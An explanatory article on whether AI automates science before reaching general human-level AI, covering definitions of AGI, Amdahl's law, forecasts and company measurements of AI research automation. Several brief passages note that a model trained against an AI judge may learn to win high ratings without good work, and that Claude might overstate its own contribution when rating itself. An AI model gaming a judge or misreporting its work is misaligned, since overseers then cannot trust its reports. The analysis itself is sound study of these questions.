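# Whether automated science arrives before or after general human-level AI

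## What "automated science" and "general human-level AI" mean

Automated science means AI systems that do the whole research process in a field, from choosing questions to establishing results, without needing human researchers. General human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across the whole range of work or thinking. Forecasters disagree about which will arrive first, and much of the disagreement comes from how they define the two terms.

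The order matters because automated research can speed up AI development. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* gave the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) to AI that could do everything people now do to speed up science and technology. The number of human minds, which grows slowly, now limits innovation. Machines that could do research, including research on making more and better machines of the same kind, would remove that limit, because more ideas would lead to more researchers, who would have more ideas. Karnofsky thought that something narrower than AGI might be enough to start this loop. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, likewise raises the possibility that systems short of AGI will automate much of AI research and so bring AGI sooner. If they do, it will be too late to start preparing for fast change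 when general AI arrives.

### How much of the research, and in which field

"Automating science" can mean at least three things, which may happen years apart. AI may speed up human scientists, for instance by searching the literature or writing their code. It may do most research tasks while people supervise. Or it may make human researchers unnecessary, and only then is science automated in the sense defined above. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a scale that helps to distinguish these. It breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI does. At 2, AI helps while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person corrects and approves the result. At 5, people have little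 or no part in the task.

A field that scored 4 on most of its tasks might look almost finished. It could still be a long way off, for a reason that is plain arithmetic. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster than before, and people do the rest at their old pace. The whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at 90 percent, even infinitely fast AI makes research only ten times faster. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. A participant in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum exchange about AI research, used it to argue that if at least 1 percent of the workload consists of activities that AI barely helps, progress can accelerate at most a hundredfold. The participant conceded that the limit is less strict than the formula suggests, because brilliant choices of experiment could partly make up for slow execution.

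Several well-known milestones cover most of the work but not all of it. The "superhuman coder" of AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid progress, does the coding tasks of AI research thirty times faster than a company's best engineer. The definition covers implementing experiments but not thinking of them or ranking them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a similar milestone, the "automated coder". A company that reached either milestone could still need its researchers.

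People can be unnecessary to different degrees. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suggests imagining what would happen to a sector's output if all the people were removed. Farming would produce nothing, however good the tractors. A sector reaches what she calls "adequacy" when machines could keep it going on their own, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would hurt more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output, as it already would in chess. Cotra guesses that AI research will reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more. She counts AI research as fully automated a little beyond parity, when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its rate of progress. That is a reasonable threshold for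 other sciences too. Adequacy would be a poor one, partly because it could pass unnoticed, since no one would hand research over to machines that could barely manage it.

The field being automated matters as much as the degree of automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the think tank RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked, lists the automation of scientific research and the automation of AI research as separate targets. AI research gets most of the attention because its experiments run on computers and its results can improve the AI doing the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that some observers already take the heavy use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that full automation is coming. Mathematics and much of theoretical physics also need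 no laboratory, but a new theorem does not usually make the system that proved it more capable. In experimental science, a person or machine has to handle the cells, samples and instruments. RAND's definition of research automation covers everything from forming hypotheses to executing experiments, so a system that could only propose experiments would not meet it. Automated science might therefore arrive before general human-level AI in mathematics but not in cell biology.

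### Compared with whom, and at what

Definitions of AGI are even looser. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence discussed a dispute over whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model already qualified as AGI. The commentator Dean Ball thought the model basically met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because it could not, for example, run a profitable vending machine.

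Three standards cover most of what forecasters mean.

Some definitions set the bar at a typical person's performance on mental tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and deliberately excludes physical skills. Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, across ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample, and a much stronger one would reach the 99th percentile on every faculty. The argument for a modest bar is that people are our standard example of general intelligence, and *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* complains that expert-level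 definitions disqualify nearly all of them. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objected that this moved the goalposts from where they had been when he and Legg discussed them a year earlier.

Sarma and colleagues describe a standard that AI meets if it matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Such an AI could take over almost all work that people do through a computer.

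**Some definitions cover all or almost all tasks, including physical ones.** The "Replacement AI" of Hendrycks and colleagues does almost all tasks, including manual work, better and more cheaply than people. The AI Impacts surveys of researchers use a comparable standard called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A comment under *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* gives a more everyday version, in which a robot has to walk into a random American home and make coffee with whatever machine it finds there.

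### Which orders are possible

If "general" means able to do every task, automated science cannot arrive after general AI, because science consists of tasks. This follows from the definition, so evidence about laboratories or benchmarks could not change it. The argument fails if "general" means able to do what a typical person can, because typical people do not do science. In that case, either could come first. A machine might pass for an educated adult but contribute nothing to chemistry, or it might prove new theorems but be unable to recall what someone told it the day before.

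An expert remote worker, meaning a machine that matches experts in *any* remote job, would already have automated AI research and mathematics, because people can do both remotely. The same does not follow for experimental science, because part of it happens at a bench.

| "General" means | AI research | Mathematics and other desk science | Experimental science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical person on mental tasks | Before or after general AI | Before or after | Before or after |
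| An expert in any remote job | Before or together | Before or together | Before or after |
| Every task, physical included | Before or together | Before or together | Before or together |

Most published definitions say "virtually all" or "almost all", which leaves room for a few exceptions. If research is one of them, automated science can arrive after general human-level AI, contrary to the table. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out another gap: the educated-adult standard does not settle whether performing well when prompted is enough. This omission is serious for the order of events because a system that answers well whenever asked might pass as a typical adult, while automated science also requires deciding what to ask.

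The table also constrains only the order of the two events. Where it rules out automated science coming later, science could still be automated a decade earlier, or be the last task automated, in which case the two events coincide. The table also doesn't establish whether a machine able to do all of science could also do everything else (the claim that science is "AI-complete").

Whether automated science comes before or after AGI can depend on the definition of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg distinguishes a "minimal AGI", which handles the mental tasks that most people perform, from a "full AGI", which covers the entire range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If machines learned to do science on their own during that interval,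 automated science would have arrived after minimal AGI but before full AGI.

Cotra thinks that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. People can also seem to disagree when one is predicting when a capability will exist and another is predicting when people will use it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, who could both be right. Comparing when automated science and general human-level AI arrive only makes sense if both are dated the same way, and the natural choice is the date when a system with the capability first exists. But the RAND review also finds that substantial disagreement remains after people agree on definitions and data, even among those with similar training in the same organisations.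 This remaining disagreement is about what machines will learn to do first.

### Uneven machines and checkable work

AI has a jagged capability profile, meaning that one system is far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. If machines improved at everything together, the milestones would fall close to each other and their order would hardly matter. The image of a jagged frontier comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts that AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this unevenness by adapting psychological tests for people, with ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.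 Its total of 57 is out of date as a measure of AI, but the individual scores illustrate the pattern well. The spread is wider when physical work is included. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding from this year's AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of the field, that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, even as scores on software work rise rapidly. Such gaps need not prevent AI from doing research. *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay by the economist Noah Smith in Noahpinion, argues that AI can advance science with roughly human reasoning because it also has a computer's speed and memory and can read a whole literature in minutes.

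Training accounts for part of the unevenness. A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check easily and automatically, such as code with tests or a formal proof. Karnofsky illustrates why that matters with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After each game, training adjusted the program's internal connections so that it associated the positions it had seen with the side that went on to win. After a vast number of games, it could pick strong moves. The rules of chess determined the winner of each game, so no human had to judge it. Tests can check code and proof checkers can check mathematics in the same way, but nothing comparable exists for a research programme as a whole. Karnofsky considered having human judges rate how far an AI's work had advanced science, but called the idea wildly impractical. He expected developers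 to train AIs for separate research roles, and to train other AIs to judge the originality and correctness of their work. Checkability may not be the whole explanation. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about very large programming jobs, attributed much of the success to how easily such jobs split into pieces for workers who know little about the whole. If that is right, automatic checks will help less with research that can't be divided this way.

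From the same uneven record, forecasters have drawn four different conclusions about the order:

- **Science first:** machines will automate science while they still fail at much of what ordinary people do, because research needs no body of its own and few social roles.
- **AI research first:** AI companies will automate their own research before other sciences and before most other jobs, because the work happens on computers, much of it is measurable, and they gain the most from it.
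- **Ordinary work first:** machines will take over most ordinary jobs before they can do science alone, because research demands broader abilities than those jobs do.
- **Judgment last:** machines will learn almost everything else before they acquire research taste, the judgment that guides a researcher's choice of problems, experiments and moments to stop.

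## The view that science is automated first because it needs fewer abilities

The science-first view owes most to Karnofsky's 2021 essays on PASTA, although he left open whether PASTA would come before AGI. He introduced the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI, and he wrote only that PASTA "might be" narrower. When he said that something narrower than AGI would be enough, he meant enough to transform the world.

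Karnofsky gave reasons why PASTA might be narrower. It could be a collection of systems, none of them general. He expected companies to build many kinds of AI, each earning its own revenue, until some set of them could do all the research work that used to need a person. "Manager" AIs would divide the work among the others. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he added that extreme automation need not reach the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes.

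When Karnofsky discusses the order of automation, he mostly warns against assuming that science will come last. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he wrote that it would be "polite" of AI to take over truck driving and assembly work first, then teaching, then medicine and law, and science last, because everyone would then see it coming. He saw no reason to count on that order. Computers played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell photos of dogs from photos of cats.

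Other passages in the same essays by Karnofsky give reasons to doubt that science would come first. In one of his routes to PASTA, an AI starts with "generic human abilities", learning to study textbooks and brainstorm, and then picks up science as a student would. Such an AI would already be fairly general. He also considered that AI might match the brains of insects, then mice, monkeys and people, in which case it might not match even a nine-year-old until the very end. *Forecasting transformative AI* summarises the forecast he trusted most, which estimates when someone could afford to train an AI on the hardest tasks people do, with research as his example.

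Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50 percent, drawing partly on forecasts of human-level AI. He noted in a footnote that these forecasts should understate the chance of PASTA, since they concern something at least as capable, but he didn't think this was "a major issue". This is the best clue to how large a gap he expected, and it suggests he didn't expect science to be automated decades before everything else.

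### Importance and order

Several heads of AI companies describe science as the main way AI will benefit people, but this is not a prediction that science will be automated first.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that "powerful AI" will arrive first and a surge of scientific discoveries will follow. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he assumes that such AI already exists, describes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and predicts 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology over the next five to ten years. The geniuses' abilities extend beyond science, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he imagines 50 million of them, each far more capable than any "Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". Elsewhere he lists similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance, law and translation, and attributes them to general abilities that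 grow with computing power. By most standards for mental work, this AI would be general human-level AI, and able to do science, from the day it arrived.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AI to cure all diseases and "solve energy", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI expects its effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else". Altman also compares AI to the transistor, which spread throughout the economy. Both men are describing how important AI will be, and in the statements Epoch AI reports, neither says whether science will be automated before other work. AI could do the most good in science even if science is among the last jobs that machines can do alone.

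Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett state this order most clearly in their Epoch AI essay, which describes a world in which AIs would "first automate science, then automate everything else", but they argue that this is probably wrong. Among enthusiasts, Sam Rodriques comes close to stating it. He runs FutureHouse, a laboratory that aims to build AI that asks its own questions and performs its own experiments without humans. He said in Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (2025) that AI could make a discovery worthy of the prize "by 2030 at the latest". However, the article gives no date from him for general AI and leaves open whether an AI scientist would need to be a general AI.

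### The argument in steps

The full argument therefore has to be pieced together. It is stronger than any of these quotations:

1. Much of science is reading, reasoning, calculating and writing.
2. A scientist needs no body if others run the experiments.
3. Research needs little of the trust, legal standing or personal presence that many jobs need.
4. A discovery needs one success among many attempts, whereas a driver or nurse must almost never fail.

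If all four are true, a machine could have every ability that science requires while it still lacked several that ordinary jobs require.

The first step fits Karnofsky's account of what PASTA would have to learn: to study science from teachers, textbooks and homework, and then to ask questions, do analyses and write papers. The difficulty of these tasks for people is weak evidence that they will be hard for machines. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil 2024) gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s. Drawing a box around each cat in a photograph is easy for people, but machines didn't match them until the 2010s.

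Some discoveries need only this kind of work. James Zou of Stanford and his colleagues gave an AI system a published paper on COVID-19 and the genetic data behind it. According to Scientific American, the system found that certain immune cells in patients were more likely to swell as they died, which the paper's authors had not explored.

Erdil and Barnett reply that "much of science" is not enough. They went through the tasks that make up research jobs and judged that many needed more than abstract reasoning. AI can also reason from data without understanding what explains it. Scientific American describes a study in which an AI model predicted how a planet orbits a star but could not reproduce the laws of physics behind the orbit. That finding is a warning about models that learn to predict, but it is weaker evidence about systems that can write down a hypothesis and test it. Still, step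 1 shows only that AI can do a large part of research, and Amdahl's law implies that the remaining part could slow the whole process.

### Borrowed hands and borrowed trust

Amodei answers the objection that AI has no body by describing a "virtual biologist" that performs all the tasks biologists do. It would control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. Many senior scientists already direct experiments this way and rarely run them themselves.

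This would count as automated science if the people doing the lab work were technicians who only followed instructions, because the AI would then have replaced the researchers. People who notice that a culture looks wrong and change the protocol are still doing some of the research. Karnofsky described the weakest point of his argument as the possibility that AI could propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulatory clearance. He conceded that he had not worked out how each activity could be automated.

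Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a different objection to step 2. He told Scientific American that lived experience helps researchers work out basic principles, and that AI will struggle to ask fresh questions because it learns about the world only through data. If he is right, a scientist needs to have a body, or to have had one, even when someone else does the experiment. The objection is weaker for pure mathematics or the physics of subatomic particles, where nobody has lived experience of the objects they study.

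Step 3 has a good deal of truth in it. Even if a machine can treat patients competently, a hospital can't let it do so until a regulator has licensed it and someone is liable for its mistakes. An AI faces few such obstacles while it searches for a better battery material. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a sense of the delay that other jobs could face. He estimates a 25 percent chance that AGI would take less than three years after its release to spread through society, get past regulation and learn particular jobs, and a 50 percent chance that it would take less than ten.

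But these are delays in using a machine that already exists. If the milestone is the first system with the capability, it makes no difference that a machine able to do all of a nurse's work lacks a licence. Step 3 is therefore a better argument that people will *see* science automated first than that machines will be *able* to do science first.

Social skill is the part that does concern ability, and science is less solitary than step 3 implies. Scientists recruit collaborators, persuade sceptics and compete for funding. Amodei himself says that the scientific community often delays major discoveries for years by failing to support promising work, and he cites the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. An AI scientist that couldn't win support might have its discoveries delayed too.

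Defenders of the step can reply, in part, that much of this work exists because human researchers are scarce and expensive. An AI company that runs a thousand copies of an AI scientist on its own computers need not apply for a grant for each one, and the copies can share notes without recruiting anyone. Persuasion also gets easier when results are striking. Amodei notes that regulators approve drugs faster when the effects are large, and that they approved the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines in nine months. This reply works well for research that a company can pay for and check by itself, but poorly for medicine, where patients must agree to take part in trials and regulators must believe the results.

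### One success among many attempts

The last step is the most distinctive, because it would let a rather unreliable machine do science. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A research machine with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt would have about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of making at least one discovery in 200 attempts, and would make four on average. By contrast, a nursing machine that treated each patient correctly 98 percent of the time would have less than a 2 percent chance of getting through 200 patients without a mistake, so it would almost certainly harm someone.

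Attempts could also be cheap. In a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karnofsky pointed out that training an AI costs vastly more than running it. Anyone who could afford to train one automated scientist could therefore afford to run many. Amodei adds that many of biology's great discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

Science differs from ordinary work less sharply than the nurse example suggests. Selling, designing advertisements and investing in start-ups also reward one success among many failures. A single research project can also resemble nursing, because a mistake at any stage may ruin it. Scientific American reports a study of 57 AI agents that fully completed individual science tasks about 70 percent of the time but completed a whole project, from idea to report, only 1 percent of the time. If a project were a chain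 of thirteen independent tasks, a 70 percent success rate on each would give about that result. Those agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are old, but the same multiplication applies to any agent. At a 1 percent success rate, 200 attempts would still give an 87 percent chance of at least one finished project, though a finished project isn't necessarily a discovery.

The starting probability matters a great deal. If it were 0.01 percent instead of 2 percent, 200 attempts would give only about a 2 percent chance of a success, and reaching 98 percent would take roughly 40,000. Amodei's evidence suggests that the probability is very low for most researchers. A tiny number of people make the major discoveries in biology, often the same people repeatedly, which he takes as a sign of "skill and not random search". That supports his case for a country of geniuses, but not the idea that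 mediocre machines could make up for a lack of skill by trying more often. He also observes that successful projects are often cheap ones that nobody thought promising, which helps this step more because it is a reason to try many things.

Even if each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the argument holds only if the attempts do not share a flaw and successes are easy to recognise.

Running many copies of one trained model keeps the cost of each attempt low, but the copies are likely to share flaws. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the model has a blind spot that makes every attempt fail, and that otherwise each attempt has a 4 percent chance of success. The average is still 2 percent per attempt, but 200 attempts now give about a 50 percent chance of a discovery, and further attempts hardly raise it. Karnofsky's collection of different systems would help, as long as their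 developers had not trained them all on the same data in the same way.

Recognizing successes can be harder than producing them. If four of 200 attempts succeed, many of the 196 failures will also look like successes. A check that wrongly passes 5 percent of the failures will let through about ten false discoveries alongside the four real ones, so most of what passes will be wrong. If each check takes a scientist a month, checking every attempt will take one scientist almost 17 years. Proof checkers avoid much of this problem in mathematics. But a claim about a disease may need an experiment each time, which makes the attempts expensive too.

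Karnofsky's AI judges could take over some of the checking. One judge could learn to recognise original papers from how often later papers cited them. Its judgments could then train another AI to recognise originality from only a new paper and the earlier literature. This might work for ordinary papers, but it would work less well for the most important discoveries, because other scientists can be slow to notice and cite them. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but by Amodei's account, another 25 years passed before anyone realised that it could be used for gene editing in general.

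## The view that AI research is automated before other science and most other work

Checking a result takes much less time and effort in AI research than in medicine. When a researcher changes how a model trains, a computer can measure whether the new model makes fewer errors than the old one, often within hours and without a patient trial. This is one reason many forecasters expect AI companies to automate their own research before anyone automates biology or most office work. The companies also want to automate AI research more than they want almost any other use of AI, and they own most of the records of how people do it.

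AI research includes two different jobs. Research engineers write and debug the code for experiments, keep training runs going and collect data. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power. Toner and colleagues, who use this division, report that engineering is one of the areas where AI helps most. Anyone who expects AI research to be automated first also needs to explain how AI would learn to do the scientists' job.

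### Why AI companies would start with themselves

A company that improves its models faster has better products to sell and better automated researchers. OpenAI has announced that it aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate AI research as quickly as they can, even if they dislike the consequences.

AI research is easier to automate partly because the people who build the tools also use them. They know what their models are good at, so they can divide a job into tasks that suit a model. When a model fails at something they do every day, they notice, and they can train the next one to do better. One company employee told Toner and colleagues that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

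A model may need large amounts of data from a particular job before it does that job well, and AI companies produce such data about AI research in the course of their work. Each experiment leaves behind its code, its settings and a log of its measurements. For other industries, the companies have to collect the data. When OpenAI worked with the tractor maker John Deere, for example, its engineers dealt directly with farmers in Iowa. Toner and colleagues think a company could conceivably automate all of its own research and still lack the data to make its systems useful elsewhere. This is the strongest reason for expecting AI research to be automated first because, unlike motive and familiarity, it explains why other work would lag behind.

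However, the records contain results only for the experiments that researchers chose to run. A model could learn from them how to run an experiment, and perhaps how to predict its outcome, but they don't show which untried experiments would have been better.

AI research needs data centres, even if it doesn't need a conventional laboratory. A thousand automated researchers who each wanted to do a large training run would have to wait for chips, much as chemists wait for instruments. Toner and colleagues also count designing and manufacturing better chips as AI research, and on that definition nobody could automate the field without automating chip factories. The forecast is much more plausible if it covers only software.

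AI research cannot be automated before all other work. AI engineers use many of the same skills as programmers in other industries, so machines that could replace the engineers could probably replace many of the programmers too.

### From tests to training

Passing tests can train a coding model much as winning games trained AlphaZero. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, describes SWE-bench, a standard test that gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and asks for a repair that passes the project's own tests. Training on tasks like this works roughly as follows:

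1. Someone takes a bug that programmers have already fixed, removes the fix, and keeps tests that the broken code fails and the repaired code passes.
2. The model reads the bug report and the code, then makes several separate attempts at a repair, say eight.
3. A computer runs the tests on each attempt. An attempt that passes scores 1, and an attempt that fails scores 0.
4. The training program compares each score with the average. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below it.
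5. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the choices it made in the successful attempts become more likely, and the choices it made in the failed ones less likely.
6. The program moves on to another bug, and repeats this for many thousands of them.

The model learns nothing from a bug if all eight attempts get the same score, so developers need tasks that it solves only some of the time. It also learns only what the tests measure, and a repair that works but leaves the code unreadable still scores 1.

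Suppose the task is to choose which of eight research projects a company should pursue next. Step 3 has no equivalent, because nobody has a test that only a good choice would pass. The company has to carry out a project to learn how good the choice was. Eight bug repairs might take an hour, but each project might take a month and a large share of the company's chips. In practice the company will carry out one or two and never learn how the others would have gone. Even the results it gets are hard to interpret, because a good idea can fail due to a coding mistake, and an idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one.

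One partial substitute is to try ideas on small models first. Another could be to have language models rate research proposals, much as Karnofsky imagined. AI companies already use language models as judges on a massive scale, to filter training data and grade solutions. But if a judge had not learned to recognize good proposals, training a model against its ratings would produce one that writes proposals the judge rates highly, whether or not they are good.

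### Two readings of the same evidence

The AI 2027 scenario gives the most detailed sequence of events. According to Epoch AI, its forecasters estimated when superhuman coders would arrive, partly by extending METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. In the scenario, a fictional company has these coders by early 2027 and uses them to speed up its experiments. Within months it has an AI that is better than its best people at all of AI research, including choosing experiments. That AI helps build successors that are far better at research than any person, and by the end of 2027 the company has AI that outperforms people at every mental task. A robot economy comes later. Some office workers lose their jobs to AI along the way, but AI research is fully automated before most other work.

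In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop that brought together believers in this sequence and sceptics. The closed-door workshop lasted a day and a half and included people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Among them were Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that predicts much slower change. Toner and colleagues published the findings in January 2026.

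The participants agreed that AI companies were already using their own best models for research, often before releasing them, and that the models took on new tasks with each generation. They also broadly agreed that AI research could become automated and then accelerate dramatically, and that this possibility justified preparing now. They disagreed about how likely it was.

Toner and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different pictures of how automation proceeds. In the fastest, AI does a growing share of the work and multiplies researchers' productivity by 1.2, then 10, then 100, and the faster progress soon removes the remaining obstacles. In a variation, AI's share also grows, but each improvement in AI takes more research than the last, so capabilities level off early. The third picture again follows Amdahl's law: AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but the pace depends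 on the people who think of new research programmes or operate data centres. In the last, which they call the "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make, so research could move very fast and still need people indefinitely.

New evidence is unlikely to settle this disagreement easily, because each side can explain it in its own terms. In 2025, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the model to the computer and predicted rapid improvement once someone fixed it. The two groups also disagreed about the growing list of tasks that AI could do. People who expected fast progress saw acceleration, but the others replied that those tasks were unusually easy to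 describe and score, so finishing them quickly would only mean reaching the next obstacle sooner.

Measuring the hard tasks directly would help, but few such measurements exist. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into four levels, rising from engineering to running experiments, having ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warned that there might be little sign of progress on them until shortly before full automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also worry that benchmarks may not reflect automation in real companies. One measure they propose instead is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than labour, which should rise as machines replace researchers.

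### Listing the work

Epoch AI compiled its list of AI research tasks to try to avoid "streetlighting", its term for extending whichever trend is easiest to measure. Fine-tuning a small language model is a convenient test, but it has little in common with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code when nobody has defined success.

Economists usually study automation with O\*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks. Its closest match to an AI company's researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of that job's fifteen tasks is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That task covers almost everything an AI researcher does, so it can't show which parts of the work machines now do.

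Epoch AI's version of the task list has six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, covers watching training runs and fixing them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service to customers stable. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever it thought AI might automate the halves at very different times. It made especially fine divisions in work that involves research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree so much about when AI will be able to do it.

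They then rated each task on the scale from 0 to 5. A 0 means AI adds nothing, and a 1 means it is occasionally useful for looking things up or polishing text. A 3 means AI does large pieces of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. The ratings are the creators' own judgments, which they describe as quite subjective.

A list like this could mislead by including too much or too little. AI systems may not need some of the tasks, since they could share results without writing memos for each other. They might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research and so aren't on the list.

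### Measurements from inside the companies

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, and most describe its own work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines merged into production that it could attribute to Claude. Its leaders have cited 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

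People have disagreed before about what counts as code. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Reports later suggested that this had come true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research disputed that in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

Two of Anthropic's experiments come closer to research. In one, the company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison with people is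 more informative, but it applies only to a task whose goal somebody else has set.

In the other experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, which used about $18,000 of computing power, or roughly $22 an hour. They thought of the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This is impressive evidence about the third rung of the ladder, for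 problems that come with a score. It says little about finding such problems.

In September 2026 Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own work. Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" is level 4 of the scale, meaning Claude did most of the task from a general request while a person supervised. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so nearly two thirds was at level 3, where people still direct the AI closely.

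Anthropic built this index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today reports, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that the company acknowledged that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. If Claude tends to exaggerate its own contribution, the 26 percent is too high. A constant bias would distort the comparison with February less, and bias alone can't easily explain a rise from under 1 percent.

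In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so the share of all attempted tasks that agents completed alone was even further below half.

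None of these figures measures how much faster the research is going. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Later estimates gave specific numbers. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The document for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

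METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with access to unreleased models, internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far, because it comes from outsiders and concerns the models that the research produced rather than the code that went into them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

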